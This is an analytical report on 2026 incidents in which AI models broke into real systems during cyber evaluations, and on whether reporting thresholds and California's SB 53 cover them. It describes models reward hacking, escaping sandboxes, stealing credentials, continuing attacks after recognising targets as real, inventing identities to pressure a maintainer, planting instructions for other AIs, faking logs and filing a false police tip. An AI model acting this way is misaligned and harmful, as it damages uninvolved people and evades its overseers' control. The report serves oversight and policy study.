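# Incident Reporting and Suspension of Cyber Evaluations at Frontier AI Developers

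## Cyber evaluations and the breaches of 2026

A cyber evaluation tests how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model can find and exploit security weaknesses in computer systems. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually run these tests before they release a model. They also bring in third-party evaluators, outside companies or public bodies that build or run tests of a developer's model. During a number of these tests in 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, broke into or interfered with real systems whose owners had no part in any exercise.

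A breach, meaning unauthorised access to a computer system, raises legal questions that a failed test normally does not. Somebody has to decide which events a developer must report, to whom and how soon; who investigates; and when testing must stop and may resume. The answers depend a good deal on the facts of each case, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong.

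### How the tests work

Many cyber evaluations are capture-the-flag exercises, which human security specialists also train on. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's version. Testers give the model a fictional scenario and tell it that a piece of secret information, the "flag", is on another machine on the network. The model has to break into that machine and retrieve the flag by any method it can find. In one scenario, it plays an employee of a made-up company who attacks the company's internal systems. The model works as an agent, running commands and using the results to choose its next step without a person directing it. In a follow-up of 9 September, Anthropic reported that the runs that led to its breaches each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

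Cyber evaluations have become much harder. Anthropic began in February 2025 with a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. By July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which the model must develop a working attack on software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was running cyber ranges, which are simulated networks.

Testers usually run these evaluations with reduced safeguards, leaving out the filters and monitors of the released product. A developer needs to know what the underlying model can do before deciding which protections a release needs, and a test with the filters on would mostly measure the filters. In a public notice of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it estimates a model's maximum ability by leaving out its classifiers, the separate programs that detect and block high-risk hacking activity in the public version.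 Testers vary in how much they remove. OpenAI's models also had a weaker tendency to refuse hacking requests, whereas Anthropic's kept their ordinary safety training and lost only the outer classifiers and monitoring.

With the filters gone, safety rests mainly on the sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet and other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses and limit both the code it can run and its effect on the outside world. A completely sealed sandbox makes a poor test for some purposes, because models need software packages and a human attacker would have the internet. OpenAI therefore connected its sandboxes to an internal server that could fetch packages from outside, while AISI allowed access to the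 internet itself. AISI's *Incident Report* concedes that the institute had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier generations of models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The largest breach began inside OpenAI and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public in a more protected form, played a smaller part.

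According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs began in May to leave notes for one another on the internal package server, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access at around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents on ExploitGym tasks. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic took the server down. Responders found that an unidentified person or program had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders in charge of that response did not know about the notes or understand their significance, and OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

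On 8 July agents in the rebuilt environment used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the public internet. They were looking for solutions to their test tasks and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold them. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and passed them to the others. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production data-processing workers and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud, database and messaging systems.

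Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company described a weekend attack by an autonomous AI agent system and said that it had told law enforcement. Its staff had used their own AI tools to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but they still did not know which model was behind the attack, or whether it was a commercial model with its protections broken or a freely downloadable one. Hugging Face was an affected party, meaning a person or organisation whose systems or data the model reached, and it could reconstruct almost everything about the attack except who was responsible.

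OpenAI also did not know the source of the intrusion when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as an ordinary customer, to find out whether its own data had been affected. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity around the package server from a separate intrusion, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's research cluster. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own clean-up, which linked the two investigations. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's models were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

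The agents gained access to more than they are known to have harmed. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* summarises Hugging Face's later review, which found that the only customer-facing data the agents reached was five datasets of test solutions. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI reported that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and a few more in other evaluations. OpenAI's technical report also describes an intrusion on 26 May, in which agents in an unrelated research workload used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. This account, which gives the date of the intrusion, appeared on 26 August, 92 days after the event.

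OpenAI attributes the models' actions to four patterns of behaviour that reinforced one another. Agents tried to cheat by looking up solutions, a form of reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a good score. They also rarely gave up. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The board let agents share discoveries across runs that should have been separate, and they then adopted goals from one another's messages. Most agents already had the flag but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that a grader might also check the method, which OpenAI's version did not do.

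OpenAI also says that the protections on its released products would have caught this. In experiments after the event, the standing instructions and software around the public ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is somewhat reassuring for customers but much less so for testing, because cyber evaluations deliberately leave such protections off.

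### Anthropic's four breaches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own records on 23 July. Anthropic had identified three incidents by the next day. It notified the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach by then had noticed anything.

All three incidents took place in test environments built by Irregular, an outside security company. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online, so the models could reach the internet without bypassing any barrier. Anthropic traces the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In a brief public response, an Irregular spokesperson said that the company's own investigation was continuing and that it appreciated Anthropic's openness, according to Axios'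 *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

In the case that Anthropic judged to have the most serious effects, the fictional target happened to share a name with a real company's web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead and broke in. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It continued in all four runs even after its written reasoning showed that it had come to recognise the system as real.

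Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install their tools. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package before PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. One was a security company's scanner, which checks new packages for malware. The model collected credentials from that machine and used them to get further into the company's systems.

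In the remaining incident from the July announcement, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In August, while assembling records for an outside reviewer, Anthropic found test transcripts that its first search had missed. They included a fourth breach, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September, 221 to 251 days after the breach, depending on the day in January. It was the oldest of the four cases and the last to be disclosed. For the earliest of the other three, which date from April, the delay was 91 to 120 days.

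Anthropic's explanation of the causes changed between the two announcements. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. It said the models had been told there was no internet access and so mistook real systems for parts of the exercise. By September it regretted making such strong claims about what the models believed. Its researchers had edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and re-run the model from chosen points in the record. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now identifies two faults in the models: recklessness and biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue.

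The same technique cast doubt on the most reassuring finding in the July account, that the research model had stopped of its own accord. In most of the re-runs it kept attacking, and Anthropic concedes that the original outcome may have been luck. The company's July description of the Opus 4.7 case mentioned credentials and database access, and in September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic still believes that the breaches would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

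OpenAI had a similar incident in Irregular's environment. Irregular notified it on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had told Irregular of its own findings. In a post of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described a capture-the-flag test whose fictional target shared its name with a real domain. The model reached the internet through a misconfiguration, exploited a basic weakness in the real website, and then found and used credentials to operate it. The post gives no date for the break-in. The incident closely resembles the Opus 4.7 case. Irregular also told OpenAI of related incidents at other developers in the same environment, so a fault at one evaluator can evidently lead to breaches by several companies' models.

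There were also near misses, events that could have caused harm but caused little or none. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic reported various other sandbox misconfigurations that its models had used, none of which had led to a compromise of outside systems.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

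The worst action was an agent's attempt to add malicious code to a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Other actions included sending real people messages with harmful files attached and planting instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them. Agents also used material left behind by other companies' agents, such as a publicly exposed access token that GPT-5.6 Sol picked up, according to OpenAI.

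On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Within about an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The agents' activity had gone undetected for up to three days because AISI had no monitoring on the evaluation itself. AISI informed OpenAI on 3 August and publicly disclosed the incident the next day.

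Assessments of how much harm followed depend partly on wording. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledged that some actions had a limited real-world effect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions "impacted real people and organizations" in nine of its 43 runs. Both statements can be true, because a maintainer who spends an afternoon fending off invented colleagues loses time even if no malicious code gets through.

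AISI attributed the behaviour partly to flaws in its own evaluation. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope, and near-impossible tasks seem to push models towards transgressive methods. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The instructions named the networks that the agents could attack but did not explain what they were allowed to do on the open internet, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. AISI also stressed that no agent escaped or tried to escape the sandbox, which kept them away from its other systems.

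### The events Anthropic reported in October

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour in a later, more varied set of incidents. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some of these incidents occurred during the company's everyday internal use of Claude, outside any test. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than in the earlier breaches.

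The best-known case involved no hacking. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about a killing. According to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates that notice to 7 October, 81 days after the event.

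Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls persistence, meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI and AISI had used a similar word to describe far more damaging conduct.

### The cases compared

The table shows the number of days from the event to the first public statement by the organisation whose model or test caused it. Where a developer has given only the month, not the exact date, the figure is a range or an upper limit.

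| Case | Who ran the test | Was internet access intended? | Who was harmed | Who noticed first | Days from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | No; the models got out through an unknown software flaw | Hugging Face; holders of four accounts on other services | Hugging Face | 10 from the first compromise of Hugging Face; 13 from internet access on 8 July |
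| OpenAI model and a real website | Irregular | No; misconfiguration | The website's owner | Irregular | Event date unknown; 6 from Irregular's notice to OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and a company with the target's name | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | No; misconfiguration | One company, which lost data and had records deleted | Anthropic | At most 120 |
| Claude Mythos 5 and the malicious package | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | No; misconfiguration | A security company; owners of the other systems that ran the package | PyPI's security systems removed the package; Anthropic traced it to a test | At most 120 |
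| Anthropic's research model and a web application | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | No; misconfiguration | One company | Anthropic | At most 120 |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | No; misconfiguration | Third parties that Anthropic has not named | Anthropic | 221 to 251 |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI, July | AISI | Yes | No lasting harm found; agents targeted open-source maintainers and other real people | AISI | 10 from the first day of the activity; 7 from detection |
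| Claude Haiku 4.5 and the false police tip, July | Anthropic | Yes; the task used live web pages | Philadelphia police received a false tip, which the site marked as spam | Anthropic | 83 |

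## What counts as a reportable incident

A law that requires developers to report what goes wrong in their tests must set a reporting threshold, the kind or degree of event that triggers the duty to report. There are roughly three options. A harm threshold requires a report when somebody has suffered injury, loss or damage. A barrier threshold requires one when a safeguard has failed, even if nobody has come to harm. A behaviour threshold requires one when a model has shown a dangerous capability or acted dangerously, even if every safeguard held. Aviation and nuclear power mostly combine harm and barrier thresholds. They have less use for a behaviour threshold because their equipment does not devise ways around its own safety systems.

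### Accidents, incidents, near misses and hazards

An accident, unlike a near miss, causes harm, usually serious. A hazard is a standing condition, such as a badly configured network, that makes either possible. Aviation regulators use "incident" for events that fall short of an accident, but many AI researchers use it for both accidents and near misses.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) takes the broader view. It examines reporting systems in nine US industries and describes harm as developing in stages. A hazard becomes a "situation" once it meets an outside environment, and a situation can then produce a near miss or a "harm event". Irregular's misconfigured test environment illustrates the stages fairly well. The live internet connection was a hazard from the day somebody left it open. It became a situation when Anthropic ran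 a model there with instructions to hack. If the model had found a real company and left it alone, that would have been a near miss. The runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 took data and deleted records were harm events.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which offers its definitions as a global benchmark, counts an event as an AI incident only if it has led to harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) quotes the OECD's definition. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm,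 but has not, an AI hazard. Wei and Heim count a near miss as an incident but the OECD counts it as a hazard, so a company with a duty to report "incidents" would have to report a near miss only under Wei and Heim's definition.

Even the word "harm" is open to interpretation. The OECD's online monitor, in an entry titled *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, classes the breaches that Anthropic announced in July as an incident, on the ground that harm to property had already occurred. An AI system wrote that classification, and the OECD does not present it as an official view. It treats a break-in as harm in itself, whatever the intruder did once inside. A company's lawyers could easily read the same definition more narrowly. The entry also counts three break-ins at three organisations as one incident. Whether to count repeated instances of the same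 failure as one incident or many is a problem that Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved.

### How aviation and nuclear power draw the line

International aviation has the most developed vocabulary for near misses, set out in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil flight. *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), published by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, limits accidents to cases involving a death or serious injury, major structural damage, or a missing or inaccessible aircraft. A serious incident involves "circumstances indicating that there was a high probability of an accident". The examples include a near collision, a take-off from a closed runway, and any fire on board, even one the crew put out. *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, published by Malta's BAAI, uses an older and blunter wording, "an accident nearly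 occurred".

"High probability" is hard to judge after an event that ended well. Hong Kong's air accident investigators, the AAIA, judge it with a two-part test. They first decide whether the most credible way the event could have escalated would have ended in an accident, and then assess the defences that remained. The event is a serious incident if few or no defences remained, or if only luck prevented the accident, and an ordinary incident if several more defences would have had to fail by coincidence.

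In the United States, *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (49 CFR 830.5) requires an aircraft's operator to immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, of any accident and of 12 listed kinds of serious incident. One kind is defined by a harm threshold of more than $25,000 in damage to property other than the aircraft. Most of the others describe failed equipment or narrow escapes, such as the failure of flight controls, the loss of more than half the cockpit displays, or an airliner landing on a taxiway.

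The wording excludes routine events. A collision warning on an instrument flight counts only if the pilot had to follow it to avert a substantial risk of collision. The regulation's general definition of an incident covers anything that "could affect the safety of operations", but only the listed kinds require immediate notice. The operator must also file a written report after an accident, but after a listed incident it must do so only if the NTSB asks.

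The NTSB has lengthened the list over time. The law firm Holland & Knight (2010) described six additions that year, including engine failures in which debris escapes other than through the exhaust. The NTSB added these failures because it had already lost critical evidence when it was notified of them late. The risk of losing evidence is a reason to use barrier thresholds regardless of how often near misses turn into accidents.

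Nuclear rules go further in requiring reports of events that hurt nobody. The eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, or 10 CFR 50.72, requires US plant operators to call the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about declared emergencies and a list of lesser events within one, four or eight hours, depending on the type. Operators have eight hours to report that the plant's main safety barriers are seriously degraded, or that the plant is in an "unanalyzed condition" that significantly degrades its safety. The same deadline applies when they discover something that could have stopped a system from shutting down the reactor or containing radioactive material, even if the system never failed when it was needed.

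The rule also has two exemptions that matter for AI. An operator does not have to report the failure of a single component under that last heading if a duplicate in the same system was working and available. And it does not have to report that certain emergency systems switched on if this was part of a planned sequence during testing.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) grades events by severity. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below. Raters consider an event's effects on people and the environment, on radiation barriers inside the plant, and on "defence in depth", the layers of protection meant to prevent accidents. An event can reach level 3 on defence in depth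 alone, as a 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain did by disabling safety systems. The failure of emergency power functions at Forsmark in Sweden in 2006 was rated level 2.

INES would make a poor reporting threshold by itself. States apply it voluntarily, and the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* describes it as a way to tell the public how serious an event was, not as an emergency notification system. It also excludes security-related events, but the AI breaches of 2026 do not divide cleanly into safety and security events. Wei and Heim define AI safety as protecting outsiders from the system and AI security as protecting the system from outsiders. By that definition, the Hugging Face breach was a safety failure at OpenAI and a security incident for Hugging Face.

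Researchers have not agreed on which of these models AI incident reporting should copy. Wei and Heim divide the design of a reporting system into seven choices: its goal, who reports and to whom, which types of incident it covers, how far a risk must have developed, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. The goal affects the other choices. A system meant for learning should collect as many near misses as possible, but if the goal is to hold companies to account, fear of the consequences may lead them to report as little as possible.

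They consider it unclear whether AI rules should invite reports of anything worrying, list the types of event to report, or define incidents by outcome, system behaviour or broken procedure. They are more confident that vagueness causes problems. When US rules left it unclear which safety documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that known faults were defects or related to safety. Precise wording can also fail. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then did not disclose such breaches even when the thief had also taken the key.

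### Four events under three thresholds

| Event | Harm done | Barrier failed | Dangerous capability or behaviour shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July | Only to OpenAI's own systems | Yes | Yes, once OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible |
| Hugging Face breach | Yes, though no known injuries | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's research model that stopped | Slight, unless a break-in counts in itself | Yes; the sandbox was never sealed | Yes, but stopping made it look milder |
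| False police tip | Hardly any | No; the task used live websites by design | Only if a false statement counts |

An outside authority would most have wanted to hear about the compromise of 5 July. Somebody or something had administrator control of the server between the sandboxes and the internet, and the intrusion into Hugging Face was still days away. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported a software flaw to the server's maker the next day. The maker could repair the flaw but was in no position to judge whether OpenAI should resume its hacking tests.

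A harm threshold would not have required a report on 5 July unless it counted damage to the developer's own equipment. A barrier threshold would have required one even if OpenAI did not know who the intruder was. A behaviour threshold applies only once the developer knows that, although here it might have required a report sooner. When responders traced the 27 June alert to agents in a hacking test, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

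The Hugging Face breach meets all three thresholds if the harm threshold is low enough. Much AI legislation sets that threshold at death, injury or catastrophe, which could exclude the takeover of part of another company's production systems. A harm threshold also triggers reporting late in cases like this, because the damage occurs on somebody else's computers. If the duty to report had begun only when OpenAI knew of the harm, it would not have applied during the nine days or so that OpenAI took to connect the intrusion with its own tests.

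By the AAIA's test for aviation, the event involving Anthropic's research model was probably a serious incident that ended well by luck. The sandbox was open and the outer monitoring was off, so the main defence left on Anthropic's side was the model's own judgement. The model stopped once it judged its target real, an outcome that looks minor and fairly reassuring on its own, but its judgement failed in most of the re-runs. The event also fits the nuclear category of an unanalysed condition quite closely, since the people running the test believed that the environment was offline.

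None of the three thresholds clearly covers the false police tip. No sandbox failed, because the task used live web pages, and filling in a web form is hardly a dangerous capability. A behaviour threshold would cover the tip only if its drafters had included deception of third parties. Yet the police would reasonably expect to be told in less than 81 days that a lead in an unsolved killing was false. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a test has an unauthorised effect on someone who never agreed to take part.

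Of the three thresholds, the barrier threshold works best on these cases. It covers three of the four, gives the earliest usable warning, and leaves the least room for argument about harm or motive. But it can miss incidents in tests that intentionally allow internet access, such as AISI's challenge, where agents misbehaved without ever leaving their sandbox. A regime would need a rule about effects on outsiders to cover those incidents.

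### Whether near misses should be reportable

A barrier threshold already brings in many near misses. The first reason to collect them deliberately is that accidents are rare, so learning only from accidents is slow. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. They apply these ratios to AI only conditionally, and a hospital ward is a distant comparison.

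The argument also depends on near misses and accidents sharing causes, so that studying the harmless events reveals what will produce the harmful ones. Finally, it depends on somebody being able to act on the information in time. If all this holds, near-miss reports are a way to prevent accidents with little effort, but if the causes differ or nobody acts, the reports mostly add paperwork.

The most disputed part is the claim that minor and major accidents share causes. In 1931 the American insurance engineer Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury, and generations of safety managers concluded that reducing the small events would reduce the large ones. Critics reply that disasters often have different causes. Before the 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery, BP had taken improving injury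 rates as a sign that its refineries were under control, although slips and falls are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. This is a good objection, but mainly to counting all mishaps together. Near misses of the same kind as the feared accident should still be informative.

OpenAI's records give some support to this narrower claim. According to OpenAI, an agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server on 8 May because it could not complete its spreadsheet task offline. The agents that had got out by 26 May exploited a weakness of the same general type in the same server, with help from the shared notes. They too had a task that was impossible without outside access.

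Later events give less reason for confidence that anyone can act effectively on a near miss. After finding the compromise on 5 July, OpenAI blocked the flaw behind it, removed the test environments' shared login and restricted the requests agents could make to the server. A day after testing resumed, agents got out through a different flaw in the same server. OpenAI had learned from the near miss but fixed too little, because the deeper cause was a group of persistent agents working next to a machine with an outside connection. A report to an authority would have helped only if someone there had looked beyond the repaired flaw. The Irregular case went better because, within days of Anthropic's warning, Irregular told OpenAI of a very similar breach.

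Another concern is that reports will overwhelm whoever receives them. Wei and Heim caution against setting thresholds so low that the useful reports become hard to find. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms and near harms, has had a mild version of this problem. Two years after the database's launch, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) reported a backlog of submissions that did not meet its criteria. The remedy was to put possible harms in a separate class of "issues" and to treat an event with the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as a known incident as a "variant" of that incident. Under a similar system, AISI's ten troublesome runs could probably go into one report with variants attached.

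Industry tends to find even a sorted list of reportable events too long. When the NRC invited comments on a petition to abolish immediate notices for non-emergency events, 11 of the 16 responses supported it, all from plant operators and their trade body, according to the NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021). Two responses, from a private citizen and a non-governmental organisation, opposed it. The list was still in force in July 2026. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) expects the burden on AI companies to be modest, since a company has to report only when something happens and regulators can ask for less paperwork about milder events. This reasoning is persuasive for accidents but less so for near misses, which happen all the time and would therefore require frequent reports.

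Reportable incidents are especially hard to define for AI because cyber evaluations exist to provoke attacks. A model that tries hard to break out of a sandbox and fails may have done what the testers hoped to measure, so a duty to report every attempt would penalise the developers who test most thoroughly. An exemption for planned testing, like the one in the nuclear industry, offers a way to avoid this. It would cover an attack on the assigned target, or on a sandbox wall that the testers had asked the model to attack, provided the wall held. It would not cover an attack on anything else, or any breach of a wall. The attempt of 8 May would not qualify, because the spreadsheet exercise was not designed to provoke a break-out. But since the barrier held, it is doubtful that a single attempt like that needs its own report, and a periodic summary might be enough.

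This kind of exemption works only if the testers write down beforehand what the model may attack. AISI did not specify in its instructions for the July test what the model could do on the open internet, so anyone applying the exemption would have had to reconstruct the plan afterwards, relying mainly on AISI's own account.

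## US state laws applied to the breaches

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires AI developers to report some incidents, took effect on 1 January 2026, before that year's breaches. State officials nevertheless concluded that OpenAI, a San Francisco company, did not have to report the Hugging Face breach. SB 53 relies mostly on a very high harm threshold.

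### Who SB 53 covers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the state can fine only the large ones for failing to do so.

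An evaluator such as Irregular or AISI has no duty to report under SB 53 unless it also trains frontier models. Members of the public, presumably including an affected party such as Hugging Face, may report to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES), but OES has to review only developers' reports. In mid-July Hugging Face could have told OES that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was.

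The computing cut-off may exclude some of the models involved in the breaches. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents involving their frontier models but only encourages reports about other models. If Claude Opus 4.7 was trained below the cut-off, its break-in at a real company would fall outside the reporting duty, regardless of the damage. Kaplan also writes that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check which models the law covers.

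### What counts as a critical safety incident

Much of SB 53 depends on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

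- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or do something in the same unsupervised way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Intangible property counts towards the $1 billion, but a fall in a company's share value does not. The definition also leaves out risks from information that is already public, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

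The agents' conduct in the Hugging Face breach fits this description well, because they carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded OpenAI's control. But the breach falls short in scale, which matters because of how the statute defines the four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Harm required | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their modification or removal | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
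| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Harm on the scale of the catastrophic-risk definition | No known injury, and no known loss near $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no known injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | None, but the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

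The loss-of-control provision applies only when somebody is injured, which excludes nearly all hacking, because hacking mostly harms data, money and services. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the breach. His complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Even if all of these incidents happened as alleged, the provision would have required OpenAI to report only those in which somebody was hurt.

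The clause on model weights is worded more broadly in SB 53's whistleblower protections, where it also covers damage to property. That wording helps determine which employees the act protects, but it does not govern what a developer must report.

### The state's conclusion and the deception limb

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told the state Assembly's privacy committee that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported his testimony and a later statement by an OES spokesperson that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Snow was plainly right about the three categories of reportable incident that require harm. The deception category is harder to judge, because a model's behavior can qualify without hurting anyone.

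California's statute has no general exemption for evaluations. Its only exception is in the deception limb, and it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. News coverage has tended to make that limb look narrower than it is. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

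The Hugging Face breach qualifies only if a model deceived OpenAI in order to subvert its controls or monitoring. There is some evidence of deception. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to tamper with logs, and Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reports that agents "faked parts of their own activity logs". Falsifying logs would ordinarily count as an attempt to subvert monitoring, but OpenAI could argue that an agent that did so to satisfy a grader was cheating on a test rather than evading oversight. The answer may differ from one agent to another.

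The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure hacking ability, not to find out whether its models would deceive it. A company could reply that covering one's tracks is an ordinary part of hacking, so any realistic hacking test would elicit it. The words "this behavior" seem to rule out that reading, which would exempt deception in almost every cyber evaluation, including deception that surprised the testers. It would also not cover the notes that agents left for one another during training runs in May, although leaving a note is not obviously deceptive.

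The hardest condition to apply is the last, that the behaviour demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. There is a fairly good case that it did. About 700 agents joined the attack, and a group that can do this while falsifying its records could presumably do much more harm to a hospital or a bank. But the agents were looking for test answers, and the damage they did was limited, far less than 50 casualties or $1 billion. The statute does not define "materially" or specify the level of risk to use as a baseline. In practice the developer makes the first judgement, since it must explain in its report why the incident qualifies.

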